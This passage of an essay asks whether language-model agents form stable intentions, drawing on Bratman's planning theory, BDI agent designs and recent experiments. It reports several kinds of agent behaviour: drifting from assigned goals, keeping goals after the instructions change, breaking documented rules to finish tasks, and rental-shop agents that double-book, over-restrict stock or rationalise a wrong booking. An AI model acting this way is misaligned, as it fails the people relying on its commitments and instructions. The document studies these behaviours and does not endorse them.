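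The definition specifies when an agent may give up a goal, but not how often it should check. An agent that never looked for evidence could keep a hopeless goal forever and still satisfy the definition.

When a model writes code, it may do something like the simplest part of this definition, which is keeping a goal until it is achieved. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a search for a model's internal representation of its current sub-goal. The researchers could read the next sub-goal from the model's activity at the end of the previous line about 60% of the time. The representation stayed recognizable while the model carried out the sub-goal and faded toward the end, which they interpret as the model releasing it to make room for the next one. However, each sub-goal covered only a short stretch of code, and the test gave the model no reason to drop one early.

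### When it pays to think again

In "Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents" (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. Their agents were conventional programs that scored points on a simulated grid, where holes worth different amounts kept appearing and disappearing. Bold agents finished their current plan before considering a new one, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time on planning. The cautious agents did better when it changed quickly. Bold agents improved if they also replanned after certain events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for.

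A simple rule explains this pattern. Reconsidering is worthwhile when

chance that it changes the plan × gain if it does > cost of reconsidering

Suppose A has 20 tables to copy and could review its whole plan after each one. A review takes 2 minutes, and catching a reason to change the plan saves 60 minutes of later work. If the chance of such a reason is 1% per table, a review saves 0.6 minutes on average, less than the 2 minutes it takes, so A should keep copying. If the chance is 10%, a review saves 6 minutes on average, so A should do one. The break-even chance is 2/60, or about 3.3%. If B then reports missing orders, the chance might rise to 50% and the time saved to five hours, so A should review its plan.

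Estimating the chance and the gain is itself a kind of rethinking, so applying the rule takes effort in every case. Bratman answers that people rely on habits about when to reconsider, and that these habits are reasonable if they work well over time. The person who pays a little more than expected at the theater and goes in anyway is following such a habit.

An agent can therefore fail by dropping a goal when little has changed or by keeping it when a lot has changed. Researchers have found both failures in language models.

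### Goal drift

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behavior moves away from its assigned goal over a long run. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured it in four models from 2024. Each model managed an imaginary investment firm's portfolio, with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each available stock suited only one of these goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news stories and emails that favored the other goal, though none told it to change goals.

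The researchers compared each run with a run that had no such pressure:

drift = share of budget spent on the assigned goal without pressure − share spent on it with pressure

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. A negative result counts as 0.

When the instructions only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the stronger models, drifted the most from profits, with scores above 0.9. Drift fell significantly for every model when the instructions added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore emissions, or the reverse.

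Some of this drift may have been a response to reasons. Emails worked best when they appealed to the model's training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example by arguing that a change would help pension funds, and less well when they made blunt demands. A human manager who had only been told to maximize profits might also give some weight to a letter about polluted groundwater. The stronger instructions may have worked partly by telling the model that such considerations didn't count.

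Other runs are harder to explain this way. Arike and colleagues told the agents to pursue profits as a step toward reducing emissions, then return to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the change, even when it had spent 64 quarters on profits. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. The agents were also worse at selling the stocks they had bought for profit than at buying the right new ones.

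One of the three explanations the researchers tested was that the agents were losing track of instructions from long ago. If so, filling the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length should have caused similar drift, but it mostly caused little. When the researchers replaced the agent's own replies in that phase with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

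The third explanation was that some models are better at restating the original goal and reasoning about it. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own, and Claude's purchases drifted for the first time when it continued a history written by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not statistically significant either, and a large gap between the two models remained.

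### Taking over another agent's drift

Newer models mostly resist this kind of pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They told each one to maximize profits, and all showed almost no drift over 30 quarters.

The measure is the fraction of the portfolio held, at a given moment, in stocks that don't suit the goal. An agent with 30% of its money in those stocks scores 0.3, and the score can fall again if the agent moves the money back.

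Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models a history in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and let them continue for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally made the drift worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximizing profits. In a harder version, where GPT-4o-mini had spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal and failed to switch back properly, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Many of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held.

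The instructions explicitly told the agents to use the whole budget, including the stocks they already held, so having bought those stocks was not a reason to keep them. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, the goal was still unachieved, possible and wanted. The agents departed from it because of their own earlier actions in the transcript, not because of an argument or a change in the world.

The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure to treat the sickest first, most recovered fully from inherited drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the models' own values could also have affected the results.

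Inherited drift would matter in the database move if B took over from A halfway, because B would receive A's transcript as well as A's work, including any shortcuts A had started to take.

An agent may also depend on its harness to keep a goal at all. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes an agent that played interactive games with its commitments stored outside the model. Its rate of abandoning its plan was 0 with the store and 1 without it. These rates come from three runs per condition on one game, and one run without the store produced no usable score, so they show only that the effect can be extreme.

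### Goals that agents keep for too long

Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent should change its goal. After a model had maximized profits for 15 quarters, they changed the goal in its original instructions to minimizing emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximizing profits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched.

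This isn't the stability of an intention. The agent had pursued profits only because it had been instructed to, and that instruction no longer applied. Cohen and Levesque's weaker version would let the agent drop the goal, and its instructions required it to do so.

In those runs the goal always came from the instructions. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested models on goals they chose for themselves, including in a fishing game that psychologists had used to study persistence in people. The player fills a net with crabs, octopuses or fish. In each of 300 rounds, the game offers some quantity of each animal. Taking the same animal as before adds to the net, while taking a different one empties it first. A full net scores a point. The offers change gradually and sometimes jump, so it is often best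 to abandon a half-full net.

The researchers calculated the indifference point, which is how much better abandoning the current animal had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. An optimal player would have an indifference point of 0. A positive number means the player stays too long, and a negative number means the player switches too soon.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best animal after switching |
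|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, abandoned goals more readily than people do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it switched animals in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each. Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have affected its score.

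People's score of 3.17 may not be a defect. Optimal play doesn't account for the effort of comparing the options every round, and on Bratman's view that effort is a reason to keep a goal a little longer than a fresh comparison would support. But that effort can't justify keeping the same animal for 300 rounds whatever the offers.

The clearest case of persistence without a reason comes from the study's main game, in which players chose a potion to brew and had to discover its recipe. GPT-5.4 played through a website, as people had, and tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they had worked. It chose the same potion as in the previous round 84% of the time, compared with 54% for people. GPT-5.4 may have misread the page, but a recipe that has just failed is a strong reason to try another.

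### Putting more money into a failing project

Escalation of commitment is people's tendency to put more into a failing project because of what they have already put in. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran a classic experiment on this tendency with one model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played a finance executive who gave $10 million to one of a company's two divisions and, five years later in the scenario, had to split another $20 million between them.

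People in the original experiment put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen itself ($4.65 million on average) than to one a predecessor had chosen ($5.18 million). When its own division had done well, it gave an average of $14.41 million. The model followed the evidence and showed no attachment to its own decision, which is sensible but means this experiment gives no sign of stability.

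Barkett and colleagues report escalation under other conditions. Two copies of the model escalated in 99.2% of cases when they discussed the decision as equals, compared with 46.2% when one copy only advised the other. These figures may be unreliable. The paper also gives them as the average shares of money that went to the consumer division, but two groups of nearly equal size with those averages would have an overall average of about 73%, and the paper reports 48.7%.

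In a further test, the prompt described a vice president who had championed the failing division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce with a child's college tuition to pay. The model gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. But the model had made no earlier decision in this test and was playing a character most readers would expect to keep funding the division, so the result shows that it can imitate escalation when a story calls for it.

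Telling an agent to commit does not reliably help either. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) compares a commitment prompt with filler text of the same length. Agents given the commitment prompt behaved more consistently than those given the filler, but there was no evidence that they were more accurate.

### Sticking to an answer

If a model's own earlier decision has a special hold on it, the model should stick to that decision more than to the same words from someone else. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested this for answers to questions. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was a city's latitude. They then asked again, sometimes showing the model its first answer and sometimes replacing it with "xx". The second prompt also included advice from another model,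 along with how accurate that model was. (The adviser was fictitious.)

The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. In another version, the researchers told the model that a different model had given the first answer. It then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it could see it and 31.3% when it couldn't, so seeing the answer no longer made a change less likely.

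Simple copying doesn't explain this well. In a task where the model had to pick the even one of two numbers, researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one and still presented it as the model's own. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its real answer.

The model also responded to reasons. It changed its answer more often when the adviser was more accurate, and less often when it had been more confident. But it gave disagreement too much weight. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes's rule, its confidence should fall to

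(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

and it should keep its answer. When the model couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell on average by 2.58 times as much as it should have. In this example, that would take it from 80% to about 37%, and it would change its mind.

A model's earlier answers seem to affect its later ones in many models. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports this effect in 22 open models, where, for example, a model's answer to "Is chess a sport?" affects its answer to "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Within each model, the effect depends on a single direction in its activations, which is the same across topics. Removing that direction largely removes the effect and does little harm to the model's general abilities.

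These experiments test models' answers rather than their plans. A question about latitude has a right answer regardless of what the model said first, and the model's first answer is some evidence of it. A plan can be worth keeping even if it isn't evidence of anything. If A arbitrarily chose 2 a.m. over 3 a.m., the reason to keep to 2 a.m. is that A has settled on it and B may have planned around it. Kumaran and colleagues show that a model can treat its own words differently from the same words by another author, as a commitment to a plan would require. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on an agent's plan.

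### Signs of commitment in people

Psychologists have found ways to detect commitment in behavior without asking people about it. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, asked people to guide a hungry character on a grid to either of two restaurants in as few steps as possible. They compared the players with a program that always took the path with the highest expected reward. A separate conference paper with almost the same title, *Intention beyond Desire*, lists four signs of commitment, which the 2023 experiments illustrate:

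1. **Resisting disruption.** As soon as a player's moves had shown which restaurant they were heading for, the game pushed the character closer to the other one. Of 50 people, 35 still went to their original choice, and none of 50 runs of the program did.
2. **Exclusiveness.** At a crossroad, one path led to a single restaurant and an equally short one kept both within reach. After four steps of play, people took the path to a single restaurant about 86% of the time, while the program had no preference.
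3. **Deliberation.** Commitment takes time to form. In an online repeat of the experiment, people who met the crossroad at the very start took the path to a single restaurant only 34% of the time, but 64% did so after four steps.
4. **Temporal leap.** People settle on their next goal before they reach the current one. In a game with a stream of targets, they preferred one that was already on the map to a new one at the same distance. They chose the old target 17% of the time when it was five steps farther away, and the new one only 4% of the time when it was.

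Cheng and colleagues describe this as a bias toward a chosen goal, not a complete refusal to change. In the last game, people chose the closer target more often as the difference in distance grew.

No published test seems to have looked for these signs in language models, although Okcu and colleagues have already had one navigate a grid. Resisting disruption would be the weakest evidence, because a model could keep heading the same way by copying the pattern in its transcript. Exclusiveness and temporal leap would be stronger evidence, since a model couldn't produce them just by repeating its last moves.

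### Reasons or inertia

The best evidence of stability that responds to reasons comes from GPT-5.1 in the trading simulation. It kept its goal under pressure, recovered from drift that another model had begun, and changed its goal when the instructions changed. But the harness gives the model its instructions at every call, so an agent that simply followed the current instructions, without settling on a goal itself, would behave the same way. This behavior therefore doesn't establish that the agent has a stable intention of its own.

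Gemini 2.5 Pro's play in a fishing game comes closer, because the model chose its own goals. It kept an animal as its goal somewhat longer than was optimal, gave it up when another was much better, and then nearly always picked the best one. This is roughly how Bratman's planner behaves. But the human data from this game were public, so the model may have seen them in training. A mere tendency to repeat earlier choices, which a much better option can overcome, would also produce this behavior. Williams similarly suspects that a model's internal plans are only biases toward an ending.

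Most of the other results fit inertia or suggestibility better than commitment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept its goals whatever happened, the 2024 models gave in to a series of emails, and o4-mini followed the latest figures as if it had made no earlier decision. Reasoning seems to help, at least for Claude. Current models are more capable than any of these and may do better, but higher scores on the same tests wouldn't settle whether an agent was committed to its own decision.

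For that, an experimenter could combine Kumaran and colleagues' comparison with the rule for reconsidering. Suppose again that A's list puts billing before search. Before starting, A learns that the other order would save either two minutes or three hours. In some runs the list is A's own, and in others the harness presents the same list as another team's suggestion.

| Kind of agent | Own list, saves 2 minutes | Own list, saves 3 hours | Other team's list, saves 2 minutes |
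|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, and responsive to reasons | Keeps the order | Changes it | Changes it |
| Follows whatever is in its transcript | Keeps the order | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Decides afresh every time | Changes the order | Changes it | Changes it |

Working out a new plan has to take longer than the two minutes it would save, or A would be right to change the order of its own list too.

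## Whether a plan limits what an agent considers next

A has decided to keep the shop's old order table until B's tests pass, in case the new database fails. An hour later, the user asks A to free up disk space. The old table takes up 40 gigabytes, so deleting it would be the quickest way. If A intends to keep the table, it shouldn't weigh that option against the others. It should look for space elsewhere, such as in old logs, unless something important has changed.

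A also has to work out how to carry out the intention. If a nightly cleanup job removes old tables, A has to exempt this table, or it will have an end without the means to achieve it.

### The filter and its override

Working with two AI researchers, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned these two roles of intention into a design for an artificial agent. Their starting point was that thinking takes time and the world can change meanwhile, so an agent needs some way to think about less. The design works as follows:

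1. A means-end reasoner proposes ways of carrying out the agent's existing plans, and an opportunity analyzer proposes responses to changes in the world.
2. A compatibility filter compares each option with the agent's plans and beliefs.
3. Compatible options go to deliberation, which weighs them and produces new intentions.
4. Incompatible options normally go no further. But each one also goes through a filter override, a set of conditions under which the agent should think again. If an option meets one of them, the agent weighs it against the plan it conflicts with.

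In A's case, deleting the old table would fail the compatibility filter. A warning that the live service will stop in ten minutes if the disk fills might trigger the override. A would then compare deleting the table with keeping it, and could still keep it.

The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it could check just for overlaps in time and place, and they accept that such a simple filter will make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the plan, and a "clogged" one blocks some that don't. Whether plans conflict depends on how much detail the agent has filled in. Someone who plans to spend all their cash at lunch can't also plan to buy a book with cash, but they can plan to buy the book and leave open how to pay, because they could use a card.

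The override involves the same trade-off as the rule for reconsidering. Rosie, an imaginary repair robot, arrives to replace a screen's picture tube and finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Reconsidering is worthwhile here because turning the contrast up is far cheaper than replacing the tube. If she finds instead that the old tube can be repaired, comparing repair with replacement may take more time than the better choice would save. No agent could be designed to reopen its plans exactly when doing so is worthwhile, because it would need to know the result of the deliberation in advance.

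### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

Programmers later built agents of roughly this kind, known as belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe a program that stores beliefs, desires, and intentions separately. In each cycle, it generates options from recent events, adds some of them to its intentions, acts, takes in new events, and drops intentions that it has achieved or can't achieve.

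The intentions have to be consistent with one another, and any change to them has to pass a compatibility check. In Rao and Georgeff's cycle, this check comes after deliberation, when the agent adopts an option. It therefore keeps out conflicting plans but does not necessarily spare the agent from weighing them, as the 1988 filter was meant to do.

Their main application was an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport. One of its agents works out the best landing order and keeps to it until every plane has landed or the next one can't make its slot. It doesn't recalculate when the wind changes if the planes can still arrive on time.

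An intention is easy to find in a belief-desire-intention program. According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), pursuing an intention typically means that the agent has selected a plan for execution. The program can look up that plan and compare a new option with it.

### Language models and the missing filter

A plain agent loop has no step that compares each option with the agent's plan before the model considers it. A's decision to keep the table is a line in the transcript, and the model works out each next token from the whole transcript, including the user's request and the list of large files. Its training also affects what it writes, and deleting old tables is an ordinary part of moving a database. The line can make deletion less likely, but the model can still consider it.

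The planning theory defines intentions by what they do, so a trained network could filter its options without a separate component for it. An agent with a filter can still think of a conflicting option, since in the 1988 design other parts propose options before the filter checks them. If A reasons "I could drop the old table, but I'm keeping it until the tests pass", that is what a filter would produce. If A weighs the 40 gigabytes against the chance of needing the table, it is deliberating, even if it decides to keep the table.

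Some developers combine a language model with BDI ideas, and they differ in how much they leave to the model. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), which simulates how people take up technology, feeds text labeled as beliefs, desires and intentions to a model, and the model chooses the action. The labels add no filter. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe two closer combinations:

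- **ChatBDI** uses a language model to update the agent's beliefs and select its intentions, inside a conventional BDI program.
- **NatBDI** relies on plans that developers write in a restricted form of English. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another checks whether a plan's conditions follow from the agent's beliefs. If no plan fits, a separately trained component chooses the action.

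*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a stricter division, in which models may draft plans but only the surrounding program can adopt them. "Adoption filters" determine when a candidate goal becomes an intention, for example after a feasibility check or a person's approval. The game-playing agent in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* works similarly, but it did not complete any level in 52 runs, so it offers no evidence that the arrangement improves results.

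A program can filter out only the conflicts it recognizes. It could easily block a command that names the old table, but a simple filter would miss a general cleanup script that deletes the table without naming it. Using a language model to judge conflicts would catch more of them. But Bădică and colleagues list delay, fabricated information and unpredictable answers among the problems of combining language models with such programs, and a filter is supposed to save time. Filters can also block actions that should go ahead, as in the simulated week, when the program mostly blocked actions that were due.

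### Running a rental shop

*OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which cites the 1988 design, comes closest to testing the filter. A language model spends 200 simulated days running a shop that rents out camping and picnic equipment, and receives about 1,100 booking requests. The shop's software records a new booking without checking whether it clashes with an earlier one. The model also starts a new session every day, so a booking from an earlier day can limit its choices only if the model checks its notes or the shop's records.

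The researchers checked whether each new confirmation left an earlier booking short of equipment it would otherwise have had. They ran each model once in each of two simulated worlds. They calculated the share of bookings kept by dividing the number the shop fulfilled by the number it either fulfilled or failed to fulfill through its own fault.

| Model | Confirmations that left an earlier booking short, world 1 | World 2 | Bookings kept, average |
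|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.1% | 0% | 95.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7.5% | 1.9% | 93.8% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 15.2% | 12.5% | 84.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 16.7% | 16.5% | 72.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.7% | 17.2% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 26.8% | 12.4% | 79.1% |

Even the best model sometimes accepted conflicting bookings. GPT-6.1 Sol had promised its only long-running lantern to a customer for days 90 to 92. It looked up that booking, then accepted a second one for days 89 to 92 and described the new one as supportable. It noticed the clash on day 88, failed to renegotiate, and paid 40.50 yuan to cancel the first booking.

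Luna made the opposite mistake. To protect a booking that began on day 146, it closed a sleeping pad to walk-in customers from day 134 onward. When the researchers replayed day 135 with a looser limit, a walk-in customer rented the pad and was due to return it a week before the booking. Luna had used the shop's software to build a filter that excluded rentals compatible with the booking.

DeepSeek changed a belief to fit a plan. It knew that returned chairs need cleaning before the next customer can have them, and that it would have only one usable chair for a booking that needed three. But it had already confirmed that booking for the day the chairs came back, and it took the confirmation as evidence that same-day reuse was allowed. The chairs were still being cleaned at pickup time, so it had to cancel. In the 1988 design, an agent may assume in its reasoning that it will do what it plans,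 but its plans must also fit its beliefs about the world.

In another case, DeepSeek did something like an override. Two bookings needed the same sleeping bag and pad, so it compared their value and paid 7.86 yuan to drop the one worth 13.20 yuan and keep the one worth 73.50 yuan.

The shop also tests whether agents find the means to their ends. Sol saw that it would be one set of cookware short for a booking, but the shop had reached its limit on money tied up in equipment. Sol sold a worn mat, waited a day for room under the limit, and bought the cookware, which arrived three days before the customer. Opus learned on day 129 that the sleeping bags for a day 130 booking would not be clean until day 131. It kept preparing for a chair shortage on day 133 and lost the day 130 booking.

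A low rate of clashes doesn't prove that earlier bookings filter later options, though. Cancellations cost money, so an agent that weighed every option from scratch would also avoid most clashes. A clash may also come from a scheduling error rather than disregard for an earlier commitment.

### Prohibitions and persistence

A filter mostly rules out actions, and language models seem to follow prohibitions less reliably than positive requirements as a conversation grows. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had models read a list of formatting rules and then work through a long technical problem. In three of the four models with detailed results, compliance with prohibitions such as a ban on bullet points fell over the conversation, while compliance with requirements such as including a reference number held up. Restating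 the rules restored compliance. If A's plan works the same way, then late in a long run A might be more likely to follow "switch reads after the tests" than "don't delete the old table".

Pressure to finish can also override a constraint. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that they could complete only by breaking a documented rule. Greater persistence raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. The rate returned to about its original level only when a user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next. A planner whose only means to an end conflicts with another commitment should reconsider the end or ask someone. But these rules came from other people, so the results show only that a goal can override a constraint in the transcript, not that it overrides the agent's own plans.

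Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested commitments about a story in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* A model narrated interactive versions of 100 films while a second model, as the player, tried to skip ahead or contradict the plot. The best narrator, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a conflict in 42% of runs. Most failures contradicted established facts rather than the rules of the plot, so the result is better evidence of how well models keep track of a story than of whether they have intentions.

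### An experiment that would isolate the filter

No published experiment seems to separate filtering from ordinary weighing. One could use A's disk problem. The experimenter would first give the request to an agent with no plan for the old table and check that it often deletes it. Other runs would add the agent's own decision to keep the table, and then vary how much there is to gain by deleting it:

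| Situation | If the plan filters options | If the plan is one consideration among many |
|---|---|---|
| No plan, table of 40 GB | Often deletes the table | Often deletes the table |
| Plan to keep it, table of 40 GB | Dismisses deletion | Deletes it less often |
| Plan to keep it, table of 400 GB | Still dismisses deletion | Deletes it more often than at 40 GB |
| Plan to keep it, service about to stop | Weighs deletion against the plan | Deletes it more often still |

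The 400-gigabyte case matters most. If the plan acts as a filter, a larger benefit shouldn't sway the agent until something triggers the override, whereas if the plan is one consideration among many, it should give way gradually as the benefit grows. The experimenter would also need to read the agent's reasoning, because its final reply may not mention the conflict. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-32B could detect conflicting instructions but mostly didn't point them out.

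Another set of runs would attribute the plan to someone else, as in the test with another team's list. A plan that another agent is relying on wouldn't work, since A has good reason to respect that too. The sentence could instead describe a procedure that another agent once suggested and nobody adopted. Bratman and colleagues distinguish the recipes an agent knows from the plans it has adopted, and only adopted plans should limit the options it considers. If the unadopted sentence protects the table just as well, the agent is responding to text about keeping the table, regardless of who decided on it. The sentence should be in the same place in the transcript in both versions, because position and message role may affect which text a model follows. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) studies these influences separately.

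### A challenge from reinforcement learning

All this assumes that Bratman is right about how planning works. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that he is not. It draws on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the value of its actions from their outcomes. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, and it plans by simulating the results of possible actions.

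Suppose door X leads to room 1 70% of the time and to room 2 otherwise, and door Y has the reverse odds. Room 1 holds a prize of 10 and room 2 holds nothing, so X is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and Y is worth 3. If a prize of 30 appears in room 2, X is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 and Y is worth 24, so the agent should switch from X to Y. In experiments with several stages, people's choices often respond to later prizes in this way.

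The abstract uses this picture to challenge two of Bratman's claims. The first is that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning. In this picture, planning is a kind of deliberation, so an intention could at best form alongside it. The second is that an intention moves the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. An agent that simulates the means in order to value the ends would select both together.

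One reply is that Bratman's theory is about agents who can't simulate everything. Bratman and colleagues grant that an agent with unlimited resources could compute the best action at every instant. Real agents have to ignore most possible futures, and an intention can determine which ones. A planner that never simulates futures in which it deletes the old table has a filter, even if it chooses among the remaining futures just as the abstract describes. Bratman's planners also keep planning after they form an intention, because their plans are partial. Once they intend to keep the table, they stop deliberating about whether to keep it but still have to decide how.

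Experiments with a few quick choices are also poorly suited to detecting intentions, since recalculating takes little effort there. In the restaurant game, most people kept to their first choice even after the game pushed them toward the other one, and simulation alone doesn't explain that. Still, if people settle some ends and means together, as the abstract suggests, a language model that does so isn't thereby failing to plan.

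### Must intentions be consistent?

The filter also depends on agglomeration, a norm that some philosophers reject. Under this norm, if combining several intentions into one would be a mistake, then knowingly holding them separately is also a mistake. Butterfill (2025) discusses it in *Three strategies for shared intention*.

In a case Bratman mentions again in *Rational Planning Agency*, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The player knows the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but playing both gives a better chance of hitting one, so it seems sensible. If trying to hit a target requires intending to hit it, the player rationally has two intentions that can't both succeed. Bratman concludes that the player doesn't strictly intend to hit either, while critics can take the case as evidence against the norm.

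Gilbert Harman's work suggests one defense of the rule against intending two things that you know can't both happen. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Harman observed that, roughly, people who intend to do something think they will do it, which is why it is a joke to say that your retirement is taken care of because you plan to win the lottery. Intending both things would then mean having contradictory beliefs. This defense doesn't cover every intention, since a forgetful person may intend to mail the bills without believing they will.

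Butterfill leaves the dispute open. He points out that some people may adopt the norm as an ideal, check their intentions against it and criticize one another for breaking it, while others deliberately ignore it. What agents do when they discover a conflict is therefore better evidence than whether they ever have one. The video-game player knows about the clash from the start and has allowed for it. Sol had promised one lantern to two customers who were both relying on it, and when Sol noticed, it tried to change one booking.

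## Whether playing the role of an intention is enough

Even if A's plan to switch the reads filled every role that Bratman gives an intention, and A gave its own list more weight than the same list from another team, philosophers would disagree about whether A intended to switch the reads. No agent has yet shown all this, and Williams reaches mixed conclusions about the internal states of language models.

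### Functionalism and plans stored as text

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief, a desire or an intention because of the role it plays, whatever it consists of. On this view, a line in a file could be part of an intention if it played the right role.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply this idea to agents that store their plans as text. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident was a program that called GPT-3.5 and kept a file of English sentences about what it had seen and concluded. Every day the program gave the model the important memories from this file and asked for a plan. The program then added the plan to the file, and the plan shaped what the resident did, though the resident could revise it. One resident, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party,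 invited the others and asked them which activities they would like.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that sentences in the file can be beliefs and desires because the program determines how the model uses them. They apply three conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The states must have contents that can be true or false, or satisfied or not, and English sentences do. The states must also cause things, and the sentences in the file affect what a resident does. Finally, the generalizations of everyday psychology must be largely true of the states, and someone who reads the file can predict the resident's behavior from it in the ordinary way.

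Their argument concerns beliefs and desires, but David Lewis's version of functionalism suggests how to extend it to intentions. Lewis proposed collecting the platitudes about a mental state and looking for whatever state makes them true. The platitudes about intention would include that people who intend an end look for means to it and don't keep reconsidering it. Smallville's program meets some of them by design, because it includes the plan in the model's prompt. But a program can label a file "plans" without the model treating anything in it as settled. Lewis required only that most of the platitudes hold, so an agent that drops some of its plans without a reason could still count as having intentions, or be a borderline case.

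Two views in the same tradition are less favorable to language-model agents. Psychofunctionalists take the relevant roles from the scientific theory of human minds, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that such a theory may exclude systems built so differently from people. Eric Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up a belief, so on his view an agent with no experiences could be at most a borderline believer.

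Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They think the evidence that language models represent the world is strong, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs, desires and intentions require. Some of their best evidence for such dispositions comes from coding agents, which often write a plan in bullet points, follow it, and try something else when it fails. But they also note that the user sets an agent's goals and that each session starts without memories of the others. They cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training gives models shallow tendencies that a change of prompt can shift, rather than a unified ranking of goals.

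They think instability may be the most serious threat. If a slight change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its actions as means to one end. They suggest two replies. The first is that each session might be a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another session wrote. The second is that the differences might come from one underlying goal, such as pleasing the user. The first reply suits A better, because an intention to switch the reads needs to last only as long as the job. But it requires stability within the job, where agents have drifted from assigned goals and skipped steps of their own plans.

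### Useful descriptions and useful fictions

Interpretationists start from behavior. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote his claim that any system this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Dennett also requires the strategy to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or a designed device, in order to exclude thermometers.

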